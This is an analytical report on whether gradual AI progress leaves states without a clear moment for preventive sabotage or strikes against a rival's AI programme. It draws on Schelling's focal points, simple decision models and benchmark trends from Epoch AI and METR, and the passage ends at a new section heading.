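# Gradual AI Progress and the Missing Trigger for Preventive Action

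## What is the claim that gradual AI progress gives states no moment to act?

States have sometimes attacked a rival's weapons programme before it was finished, and some analysts now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to provoke similar attacks. A country that built far better AI than anyone else might gain an economic and military lead that others could never close, and a government that feared this outcome would have a reason to prevent it while it still could. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a theory of deterrence on that fear, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the underlying prediction that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable geopolitical advantage.

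A state that attacks a rival's AI project has to choose a day, and somebody has to explain to its leader why that day is better than the same day next month. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford writes that nuclear deterrence works partly because it has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, which everyone would recognise. AI may have no comparable line. If AI systems get a little better every month, the rival is always a little closer to whatever the state fears, but no month differs from the last by enough to justify a conflict between great powers. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, sees no definitive point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to warrant an attack. He adds that the leading state could exploit this with salami tactics, making a large gain through steps each too small to provoke a response. It would add computing power and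 enlarge its training runs (the long computations that produce a new AI model) slowly enough that its rival never saw a clear break.

An attacker risks retaliation and escalation as soon as it attacks, but attacking now instead of a month from now only denies its rival one month of progress. Waiting therefore looks better today, and it will look better next month for the same reason, although the delays may add up to a disaster. The reasoning fails if the chance to attack is about to disappear. For instance, if the rival is moving its data centres underground, the attacker has a deadline, which is when the move will be finished.

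The idea set off a public quarrel after Jacob Stokes discussed military strikes on Chinese data centres in *Superpowers and AGI*, a report that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington published on 27 August 2026. China's state-run Global Times replied in *Military strikes on China's data centers* that such talk was "indistinguishable from terrorism".

### The terms

Preventive action is the use of force, sabotage or cyberattack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by that rival is imminent. Preemption is striking first in the belief that the rival is about to attack. The political scientist Karl Mueller draws this distinction in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. He notes that a preemptive war may be lawful,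 while a merely preventive one usually is not. He deliberately defines preventive attack loosely, as any use of armed force, or of associated means such as cyberattack, to weaken an adversary ahead of a possible conflict, so long as it goes beyond normal peaceful competition.

Writers on AI often blur preemption and prevention. Hendrycks and Khoja, for example, write of states that would threaten to "preemptively sabotage" a rival's AI projects. In this report, that is preventive action, because a half-trained model is not an attack in progress. The distinction matters because in preemption, the rival's preparations to attack are the trigger, the event that leads a state to act at one moment and not another. A state considering preventive action has no such preparations to respond to, so it needs a different trigger.

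Continuous progress, whether fast or slow, means improvement in steps that are small compared with the trend before them. A capability that doubles every six months can do so in weekly steps of less than three per cent, and after five years it has grown about a thousandfold. A discontinuity would be years of progress on the old trend arriving in a single week. Even an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, could be continuous. Delaney considers that feedback loop the most likely candidate for a red line, but calls it "quite fuzzy and continuous". He thinks it would be rapid by the standards of world history but probably slow enough for a rival to detect.

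Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, but definitions vary. Mueller also requires that the system be able to improve itself and create new applications autonomously, because projections of explosive growth depend on those abilities. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, requires autonomous reasoning, learning and planning across several cognitive domains. In September 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and another contributor, distrusts the term but predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a few writers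 who think AGI has already arrived. A government that resolved to strike "just before AGI" would therefore have to choose a definition, and on some definitions it would be too late. According to Delaney, superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, has no discrete threshold either, and what matters is the gap between the two countries' capabilities.

That gap matters most if it amounts to a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. This is a very demanding condition, because the leading state would have to reduce the harm it expected from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that AGI will not make this possible against a country that has deployed its nuclear forces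 well. Nobody could test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender can respond with decoys, randomised movements and systems cut off from outside networks. He may well be right, but a state can act on a mistaken fear. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close AGI really is.

### What an attack could consist of

Mueller sorts the possible targets into hardware and its supporting infrastructure, AI models, and people. The infrastructure includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, transmission lines, and plants that make products containing AI. The people range from researchers to investors. An attacker could use long-range missiles or other conventional strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination, coercive threats, or psychological or information warfare. Sabotage ranges from an explosion to interference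 so subtle that the victim mistakes it for a fault. Most of the list is familiar from actions that states took or considered against nuclear programmes.

The choice among these means also depends on how destructive and outrageous the act is, and how readily the victim can tell who did it. More destructive acts tend to be easier to attribute. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, whereas a state might hope to conceal a small act of sabotage. Small attacks usually achieve less, but they can also demand little of the attacker, and Mueller warns that a low chance of success does little to discourage such attacks. Delaney ranks similar options by severity for the case of China acting against the United States. The mildest are cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, followed by unattributed sabotage, repeated assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes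 and finally nuclear weapons, including detonations high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the continent. He thinks the likelihood falls steeply as severity increases.

The lack of a moment to act therefore matters most for options that require an attacker to act openly and accept the risk of war. A government can start quietly probing a rival's data centres at any time, without having to justify the decision to its public or its allies. It could even take small steps of its own, beginning with cyberattacks and watching how the rival responds. But the open options may be the only ones that would stop a determined programme, and Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would.

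### Three answers

Some analysts think that gradual progress defuses the conflict. Each improvement shifts the balance of power only slightly, while a war between great powers would harm the lagging state far more than falling one improvement behind. The lagging state also has time for less destructive options, such as building up its own industry, bargaining, or copying. Delaney points out that if AI improves fairly slowly, or if the laggard can keep stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a large lead may never open, and the laggard would then have no reason to attack. Mueller allows that China might prefer to let the Americans get to AGI first and then put the technology to better use, in which case Beijing would have reason to spy on American laboratories but not to wreck them. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons supports the same conclusion, because a nuclear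 power that could still retaliate after all the steps combined has less reason to take extreme measures against any one of them. These arguments are weakest if the laggard cannot keep up, and Delaney also says that China's shortage of computing power may leave it uncompetitive even with stolen models.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same small steps, arguing that they can add up to a decisive advantage without any one of them provoking a fight. A rival may fail to act because it cannot see the steps. According to Kreps, AI has no visible indicators like missile counts, and the progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the difficulty of observing a rival's progress its central objection to MAIM. A rival may also see the steps but misjudge where they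 lead. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and Delaney reports that influential people in China doubt more often than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Delaney nevertheless expects China to track American laboratories closely, since he doubts that their security could keep Chinese intelligence out. He also sees only a narrow range of speeds at which gradual progress could take a rival by surprise. Very fast progress may catch the laggard unawares, but through a jump rather than accumulation, and very slow progress may give the leader no decisive advantage. A transition between these extremes would take months to years, which he thinks would probably leave China time to notice and respond.

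The third view is that a long approach raises tension until something sets off a war. Kreps sees the danger in what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", the period when everyone expects transformative AI but nobody knows how far the others have got, what they intend or what they would fight over. The longer it lasts, the more chances states have to misread one another. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. On this view the trigger may have little to do with AI. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there likelier to lead to war. Kreps concludes that fast progress would be safer than slow progress if states could see the fast progress clearly and not the slow. Brundage answers that speed itself is the danger,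 because hurried competitors cut corners on safety and security and rapid change causes crises. Mueller is less worried than either. He argues that leaders seldom go to war when they know the risk is large, and he sees no clear reason why deterrence should work worse over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

### Where the disagreement lies

These views conflict less directly than they seem to, because each depends on a different fact. The case for defusal depends on whether any single step is worth a war, and on whether the laggard can make up the loss by other means. A decisive advantage can build up unnoticed only if the laggard fails to see the steps or fails to add them together. The expectation of mounting tension depends on whether a government becomes less restrained as it waits, so that after tolerating many small gains it finds the next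 one, or some unrelated provocation, intolerable.

A person can consistently accept the main premise of one view and the conclusion of another. Even if no single step is worth fighting over, the steps together may be, and salami tactics rely on steps of this kind. If both sides see every step perfectly, neither can be surprised, but a government that watches its position erode may become more willing to gamble. Kreps avoids this problem by assuming that transparency calms people. She assumes that governments can observe test results and the scale of training, which those who fear an unnoticed advantage deny.

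Several quiet years would fit equally well with the view that gradual progress defuses conflict and the view that one side is drifting toward dominance while the other fails to notice. They would be only weak evidence against the prediction of mounting tension, because that prediction is about how the period ends.

Much then depends on what leaders believe, and beliefs can change faster than the technology. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) interprets their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI, and sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Officials who learn how much AI might change the world are less likely to let a rival's lead build up unnoticed,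 but they are also the most likely to consider an attack.

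## Why might a state need a conspicuous event before it strikes?

Leaders who believe that a rival's AI endangers them still have to settle on a moment to act, and other people usually have to recognise that moment too. The economist Thomas Schelling gives the best-known account of how people settle on the same point without discussing it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960). He asked people to imagine that they had to meet somebody in New York City, with no arranged meeting place and no way to communicate, and that the other person faced the same puzzle. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and when he asked for a time as well, nearly everyone chose noon.

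He later told the Richmond Fed that he had designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without communicating. A focal point is the outcome they converge on because it stands out to all of them. His sample was small and, by his own description, unscientific, and he suspected that people answered New York partly because he had asked them in New Haven, Connecticut. Still, when he asked people to match each other by naming heads or tails, 36 said heads and 6 said tails.

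A focal point has to be unique as well as prominent. When people tried to meet on a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who went to the house all met, while the four who went to crossroads each chose a different one and met nobody. On a map with three similar houses, a house would be a poor place to meet, even though it may be more striking than a crossroads.

### Why limits settle on qualitative lines

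Schelling used these puzzles to explain tacit bargaining, where the parties want different things and cannot communicate fully. In one, two commanders each draw a line on a map for their troops to hold. Both want as much land as possible, but if the lines overlap or leave a gap, the troops fight and both sides lose. Fourteen players on each side drew their line along the river on the map, and the other fifteen players drew fourteen different lines. The river may well favour one commander, but the other accepts it because he can't expect his opponent to stop anywhere else.

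He thought that negotiators who can talk to each other need such places too. Someone who has demanded 60 per cent and retreats to 50 can plausibly refuse to go further, but if they retreat to 49, the other side will expect them to keep retreating. To hold a position, a negotiator needs an answer to the question "If not here, where?", and there is no good answer at a point that differs only slightly from its neighbours.

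The same reasoning explains some of the limits that states have observed in war. Neither side used gas in the Second World War. A rule allowing gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, might have been fairer, but it would have raised questions about where and how much that "no gas" avoided. In the Korean War, the thirty-eighth parallel and the narrow waist of the peninsula were possible stopping places because an army could advance to either without seeming determined to go on. The limit on weapons was between atomic weapons and all others, since no particular size of atomic bomb would have been an obvious maximum. Schelling returned to Korea in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and in the passages that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reprints, he describes a war that was all-out within specific limits. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity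 Go to War?* quotes another passage from the book, which calls such thresholds "conventional stopping places or dividing lines" that people recognise rather than invent.

These arguments about where fighting stops also bear on where it starts, because a state that crosses a recognised line gives notice that the understanding is over. Schelling argues that an attack across the strait between Formosa (Taiwan) and the Chinese mainland would end the tacit agreement, whereas on land "all movement is a matter of degree". Gradual AI progress resembles movement on land. If a rival's newest training run is ten per cent larger than its last, a government that objects has to explain why it tolerated the last one.

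AI companies release models and announce new records all the time, but a stream of records is like the map with many crossroads, where no single one stands out. Extra information can add to the difficulty. In Schelling's tax puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax without talking, and most participants split it in proportion to income. When Schelling added information about family size and spending habits, most participants in both roles chose equal shares, because the extra detail made the incomes stand out less. An analyst who brings a dozen indicators of AI progress to a meeting may likewise make it harder for anyone to agree on which one matters.

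Gradual progress doesn't rule out a recognised threshold, because a number can be a focal point. The thirty-eighth parallel became a boundary in Korea even though latitude is a continuous scale, and Schelling noticed how strongly bargainers are drawn to round numbers and precedents. The threshold could be a round figure for computing power that both governments already use for some other purpose, though it may not be enforceable.

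### What happens when interests differ

Economists have since tested focal points in controlled experiments. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguished primary salience, where an option appeals to people for whatever reason, from secondary salience, where people choose an option because they expect others to find it appealing. An official who is privately alarmed by a new AI system has responded to its primary salience, but he has to believe that it alarms others too before he can expect them to act with him. According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, researchers have widely replicated and extended the early results, and people identify focal points easily when their interests coincide.

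Conflicting interests can make it much harder for people to coordinate on a salient option. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, 2008) paired students anonymously and had each choose X or Y. In one version, both won $5 if their letters matched and nothing otherwise. X was the more salient letter, and 76 per cent chose it, so two players picked at random had a 64 per cent chance of matching. In the other version, matching on X paid $5 to Player 1 and $6 to Player 2, and matching on Y paid the reverse. Only 33 per cent of Player 1s chose X, against 61 per cent of Player 2s, and the chance of a match fell to 46 per cent, slightly worse than if everyone had tossed a coin. In the most extreme cases, a difference of as little as two per cent in the prizes pushed coordination below chance.

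*Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) found that higher stakes helped people coordinate when they wanted the same thing, but not when they wanted slightly different things. In the experiment, 288 students at the University of East Anglia each chose A or B once. With equal prizes, the chance that two players matched was 75 per cent when 50 pence was at stake, 72 per cent at £5 and 96 per cent at £15. When the prizes favoured one player on A and the other on B by a fifth, the chance was about 50 per cent at every level.

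This is bad news for anyone who hopes two rivals will converge on a line for AI, since the leading state will want it further off than the laggard does, and by more than a fifth. But X and Y are faint cues, and stronger ones seem to work even when interests conflict. In one of Schelling's games, three players each held one of the letters A, B and C and had to write all three in the same order. The player whose letter came first would get $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Yet 9 of 12 players holding A, 10 of 12 holding B and 14 of 16 holding C wrote them alphabetically. At these rates, three players, one picked at random from each group, would all write ABC about 55 per cent of the time. If they ordered the letters at random, they would agree less than 3 per cent of the time. The samples are tiny and Schelling wasn't running a controlled experiment, but together the results suggest that an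 event rivals must converge on needs to be about as obvious as the order of the alphabet.

Students in these experiments also mostly chose alone, while governments deliberate in groups, so the evidence may be a little too pessimistic. *Groups Outperform Individuals in Tacit Coordination by Using Consensual and Disjunctive Salience* reports three experiments in which groups that could discuss their choice matched other groups more often than individuals matched one another.

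### Who has to notice

A state might need a conspicuous event because its rival has to know which step the state wants to deter, and has to interpret the attack once it comes. Goldstein, writing about a possible war between humans and AI systems, models limited war as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both observe the limits and 0.1 if neither does. If only one observes them, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore observe the limits only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. A government whose data centres have just been attacked has to make a similar judgement about its attacker. If the attack followed a step that both sides had long treated as a boundary, the victim can hope that the attacks will end once it steps back. If the attack came after years of toleration and no such step, the victim has much less idea what the attacker wants,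 and may prepare for the worst. Schelling had a related worry about retaliation at a time and place of the retaliator's choosing, because the victim might not be able to tell what limits the retaliator meant to keep.

Rivals can talk, but talking may not remove the problem. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* sets out one argument for this, which works backward from a deadline. Just before the deadline nobody has time to reply, so the talks become a game without communication. If everybody can foresee how that game would end, they can expect the same ending earlier. But this argument needs a deadline fixed in advance, and gradual progress doesn't provide one. That leaves Schelling's looser claim that negotiators need some recognisable point at which to refuse further concessions.

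Allies may also have to recognise the moment. A state that wants others to join an attack, or at least to share the retaliation and sanctions that follow, faces the problem Schelling saw in spontaneous revolt. People who would be crushed if they acted alone can rely on one another for protection only if the signal to act is so plain that each can be sure the others have read it the same way. The parallel isn't exact, since insurgents often can't talk safely and allied governments can. Governments that trust each other can agree on a day over a secure line, and they need an event only to the extent that they need a reason to agree.

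A similar problem arises inside a government. Suppose half the cabinet privately favours an attack, but each of those ministers thinks that proposing it alone would end their career. They may all keep quiet for years. A shocking event lets each of them speak because they expect others to do the same. Schelling describes a similar bandwagon effect at political conventions, where people rally to whoever seems to be ahead. The public faces the same problem on a larger scale, though how far governments need a shock to mobilise it is a separate empirical question.

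### A state deciding alone

Suppose one leader can order the attack, needs no allies and doesn't care how the rival interprets it. This leader doesn't need a focal point, because there is nobody to coordinate with, but may still never find the right month to attack.

Suppose a state would lose 100 units by attacking a rival, through retaliation and other consequences. If it never attacks, it will lose 2 units for each month of the rival's progress over the next 60 months, or 120 in total. An attack would stop all further monthly losses, so the state should attack today. But suppose its leaders also have the common weakness of feeling a loss this month as 5 per cent larger than the same loss later. Attacking today then feels like losing 105 units, while attacking next month feels like losing 102, which is 100 from the attack plus 2 from waiting. Waiting a month seems better by 3 units, and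 next month it will seem better by 3 units again.

| Months already waited | Loss already suffered | Attack now, as it feels | Attack next month | Never attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 105 | 102 | 120 |
| 5 | 10 | 105 | 102 | 110 |
| 10 | 20 | 105 | 102 | 100 |

The last three columns count only future losses. For most of the first year, the leader sincerely intends to attack next month. By the tenth month, an attack could prevent only 100 in losses, no more than it would cause, and the leader gives up the plan. The leader never decided to let the rival win, and abandoning the attack in the tenth month was correct. The mistake was to keep delaying in the earlier months, when each delay added too little to the losses to cause concern.

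A leader with no such weakness can make the same mistake if each step is too small to register. Suppose intelligence analysts can't detect a change smaller than 5 units, and each month's change is smaller than that. Every month they would honestly report no significant change, and the leader would see no harm in waiting. Any small convenience, such as a summit that an attack would spoil, would then be reason enough to wait. The leader would accept each monthly change but be appalled by the total change between the first month and the sixtieth. Analysts could avoid this by comparing every assessment with a fixed starting point instead of the previous month, although they would still have to persuade somebody to strike on a particular day.

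Small steps alone don't cause the delay. If the leader felt today's costs at their true size and the analysts counted the 2 units, attacking now would cost 100 and attacking next month 102, so the state would attack at once. The example also depends on a steady rate of loss. If the monthly loss started at 2 units and grew by 5 per cent a month, it would exceed 5 units in the twentieth month, and waiting would then look worse than attacking. Accelerating progress can therefore prompt an attack without a conspicuous event, but in this case the state would already have lost about 61 units.

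Waiting is not always a mistake. Suppose there were a 3 per cent chance each month of learning that the danger was imaginary. A leader who waited a month would expect to lose 97 units from next month's attack and 2 from the delay, or 99 in total. Attacking now would mean losing 100, so even an unbiased leader would wait. An outside observer would find it hard to tell this government from one that was procrastinating, and the government itself might too.

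### Why not simply pick a date?

A serious objection is that a sensible planner could foresee this problem and fix a date in advance, even an arbitrary one. In the example, foresight nearly solves the problem. Suppose the leader knows that he will be just as tempted to postpone next month as he is today. He can work backward from the last month in which he would still prefer attacking to giving up, and see which of his earlier promises to himself he would keep. With the example's numbers, he would postpone the attack once and then carry it out.

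Choosing a date without this foresight helps much less. Say the leader resolves today to attack in six months. When the day comes, the attack feels like 105 and another month's delay like 102, so he postpones it. He would keep to the date only if missing it carried a penalty of more than 3 units. Ordinary preparations might create a penalty that small, since ships can't stay at sea for ever and an ally that had already moved its own forces would be furious. A public announcement would also create one, but the rival would then know when to disperse its computers and put its air defences on alert.

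Another weakness of the date is that it brings no new information. On the appointed day the evidence will look much as it did the month before, and a minister who dislikes the plan can reasonably ask what has changed. An event can give the leader an answer. If a rival's AI did something frightening enough to make him raise his estimate of the monthly loss from 2 units to 6, he would attack without any prior commitment, because he would now expect to lose more by waiting than he would save. The event need not be spectacular, since only the leader and his advisers have to understand it.

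An arbitrary date works rather well for people who have to act together and can talk privately. In another of Schelling's games, two players had to choose the same letter from five, with prizes that differed by letter. One proposed R before the organiser cut off communication. Eight of the nine players who heard the proposal chose R, although they knew only that it suited the other side. A general who proposes the first of the month to a trusted ally can expect the ally to defer in much the same way. But the proposal can't guide a rival who never hears it, and it gives the public no reason to go to war.

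## Is AI progress gradual?

A leader can keep postponing an attack only while each month of the rival's progress looks small. AI's average score across many tests has risen in small steps for most of the past three years. But AI has sometimes gone from struggling with a single test to nearly mastering it within months. Many researchers also expect AI to speed up its own development, which could end the steady trend.

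### Two measures of the trend

AI progress sped up once, in 2024, and has kept roughly the same pace since, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, builds the index from scores on more than three dozen tests (benchmarks). The scale has no natural unit, but GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A later Epoch AI calculation found a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, just behind the two leaders. The record a year earlier was 150, so the latest year added about 16 points.

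The individual steps are small too. Epoch's table lists twelve new records between the end of September 2024 and June 2026, set 16 to 104 days apart. The average step was about 2 points, less than two months of progress at the prevailing rate. The largest since the start of 2025 came in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro beat the previous record by 3.2 points. Epoch's 90 per cent confidence interval for that model is about 6 points wide, so even this step is hard to distinguish from measurement error. Revisions can be as large as a typical step. Epoch's Jaeho Lee gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Mantell and Stewart give it 166.

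The table shows one unusual step, on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The record jumped from 130.0 to 136.6 less than three months after it was last set. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year, so the jump was equal to about thirteen months of progress on the old trend, or about six months at the low end of o1-mini's interval. Either way, it is the nearest thing to a discontinuity since GPT-4, and it came from a new method that could not be seen in the earlier trend.

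METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After revising its tests in January 2026, METR (2026) still found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. This curve is also fairly smooth, but it has become steeper.

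The doubling times depend a lot on which tasks METR includes. After METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although it measured mostly the same models. Its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest take. It also warned that few of its tasks were still too hard for the newest models.

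In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of a model two months older. But the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd found the same model slightly above the trend at 50 per cent success, and on the trend or slightly below it at 80 per cent.

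METR published harder tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new tests also include work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

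### Why single tests jump

Slay the Spire is a strategy video game that even the strongest AI models had trouble winning in early 2026. Mantell and Stewart write that within six months, the strongest models were winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A government that watched only this game would have seen a sudden breakthrough, even though the ECI rose at its usual pace over the same period.

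Suppose a model must win 50 fights in a row to win a game. If it loses 5 per cent of its fights, it wins only 8 per cent of games. If it loses 1 per cent, it wins 61 per cent of games, and if it loses 0.2 per cent, it wins 90 per cent. Small improvements in each fight greatly increase the share of games won because a single lost fight loses the game. Long software tasks work in much the same way if one uncorrected mistake spoils the whole job.

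The required success rate can matter as much as the choice of test. By May 2026 METR's chart of AI time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, had reached about 16 hours, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at the top. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that the model completed tasks of that length only half the time, so the figure doesn't show whether it is reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, put the same model's horizon at 4 hours for 80 per cent success. Going from 4 hours to 16 takes two doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, a government that requires 80 per cent success will see any given task length reached about eight months later than one that accepts 50 per cent.

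A state could also mistake a model's average score for a measure of the specific capability it fears. Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 overall, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 is ahead with 167.

### Why releases look like steps

An AI company improves its models almost continuously but releases them on particular days. Outsiders therefore see sudden jumps even if the underlying progress is smooth, and they see them late. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released by early November.

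In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. When he includes the internal models, he sees that jump as part of a general acceleration. A foreign government without spies in the company would have seen only the public models, and so would have been more likely to take Mythos for a one-off event.

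### One curve, two dates

Suppose two governments watch the same AI system and trust the same test. The system's time horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months, which is growth of about 19 per cent a month. The first government considers AI dangerous at a time horizon of one working week (40 hours), and the second at one working month (167 hours).

The first date is a little over 5 months away, because going from 16 hours to 40 takes about 1.3 doublings. The second is about 13.5 months away, because reaching 167 hours takes about 3.4. The governments therefore date the danger 8 months apart, though they agree about every fact. This gap depends only on the ratio of their thresholds and on the doubling time, so it would be the same if the system had started at one hour.

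| Doubling time | 40-hour week reached after | 167-hour month reached after | Distance between the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.0 months | 10.2 months | 6.2 months |
| 4 months | 5.3 months | 13.5 months | 8.2 months |
| 7 months | 9.3 months | 23.7 months | 14.4 months |

Neither date stands out on the curve. The horizon grows by 19 per cent in the month of the first government's limit, the same as the month before. Faster progress brings the two dates closer together but doesn't make either more noticeable.

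Real governments would also disagree about the measurement. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, so an analyst using the 40-hour definition could not have ruled out that the system had already passed the limit, or that it was still three doublings short, which is a year away at this pace. The first government's date may already have come. If the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, the example puts the 40-hour working week in October, and Faisal reported a week-long horizon in November. The match is loose because METR changed its tests in between.

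A government that waited for AI to complete 40-hour tasks in real work instead of on benchmarks would wait much longer. Naam calculates from company data that AI agents reach 80 per cent success only on research tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Getting from 16 minutes to 40 hours takes more than seven doublings. At four months each, that is about 29 months, and Naam thinks AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks.

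### Will automated research break the trend?

Researchers who expect a break from gradual progress mostly expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. In 2026 AI companies began to publish evidence of its early stages. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents had a 79 per cent success rate at monitoring training runs but 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models, and OpenAI stresses that people remain central.

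For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. They saw no serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more.

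Several things weaken this evidence. Different ways of analysing the index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam says part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. Their view doesn't quite contradict METR's, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs.

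Developers are unsure how much AI speeds up their work. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merged each day implied that researchers had become more than twice as productive. He assumed the new code was as good and concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

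The evidence for a break from gradual progress is even weaker outside the laboratories. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led Epoch's index. An AI that could only do well-specified research tasks would still need people to choose the problems, and their time would limit how far research could accelerate.

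The time horizon could also grow faster than its trend without any self-improvement. Todd reports that many people expect it to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because a system that can plan and correct its errors well enough to finish a task of several weeks should also be able to finish one of several months. In the example, AI might then pass the second government's 167-hour limit soon after it passed the first government's.

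Even a real acceleration may not create a moment to act. If AI doubled the pace of progress, each month would bring two months' worth, which is still small compared with the measurement uncertainty. Fitting two years of progress into one week would require research to run about a hundred times as fast, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is a factor of two. A tenfold acceleration would fit a year of progress into about five weeks. Analysts who checked weekly would still see gradual progress, but a cabinet that reviewed AI once a quarter would find two and a half years of progress since its last review.

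## Does a slow shift in power remove the reason for war?

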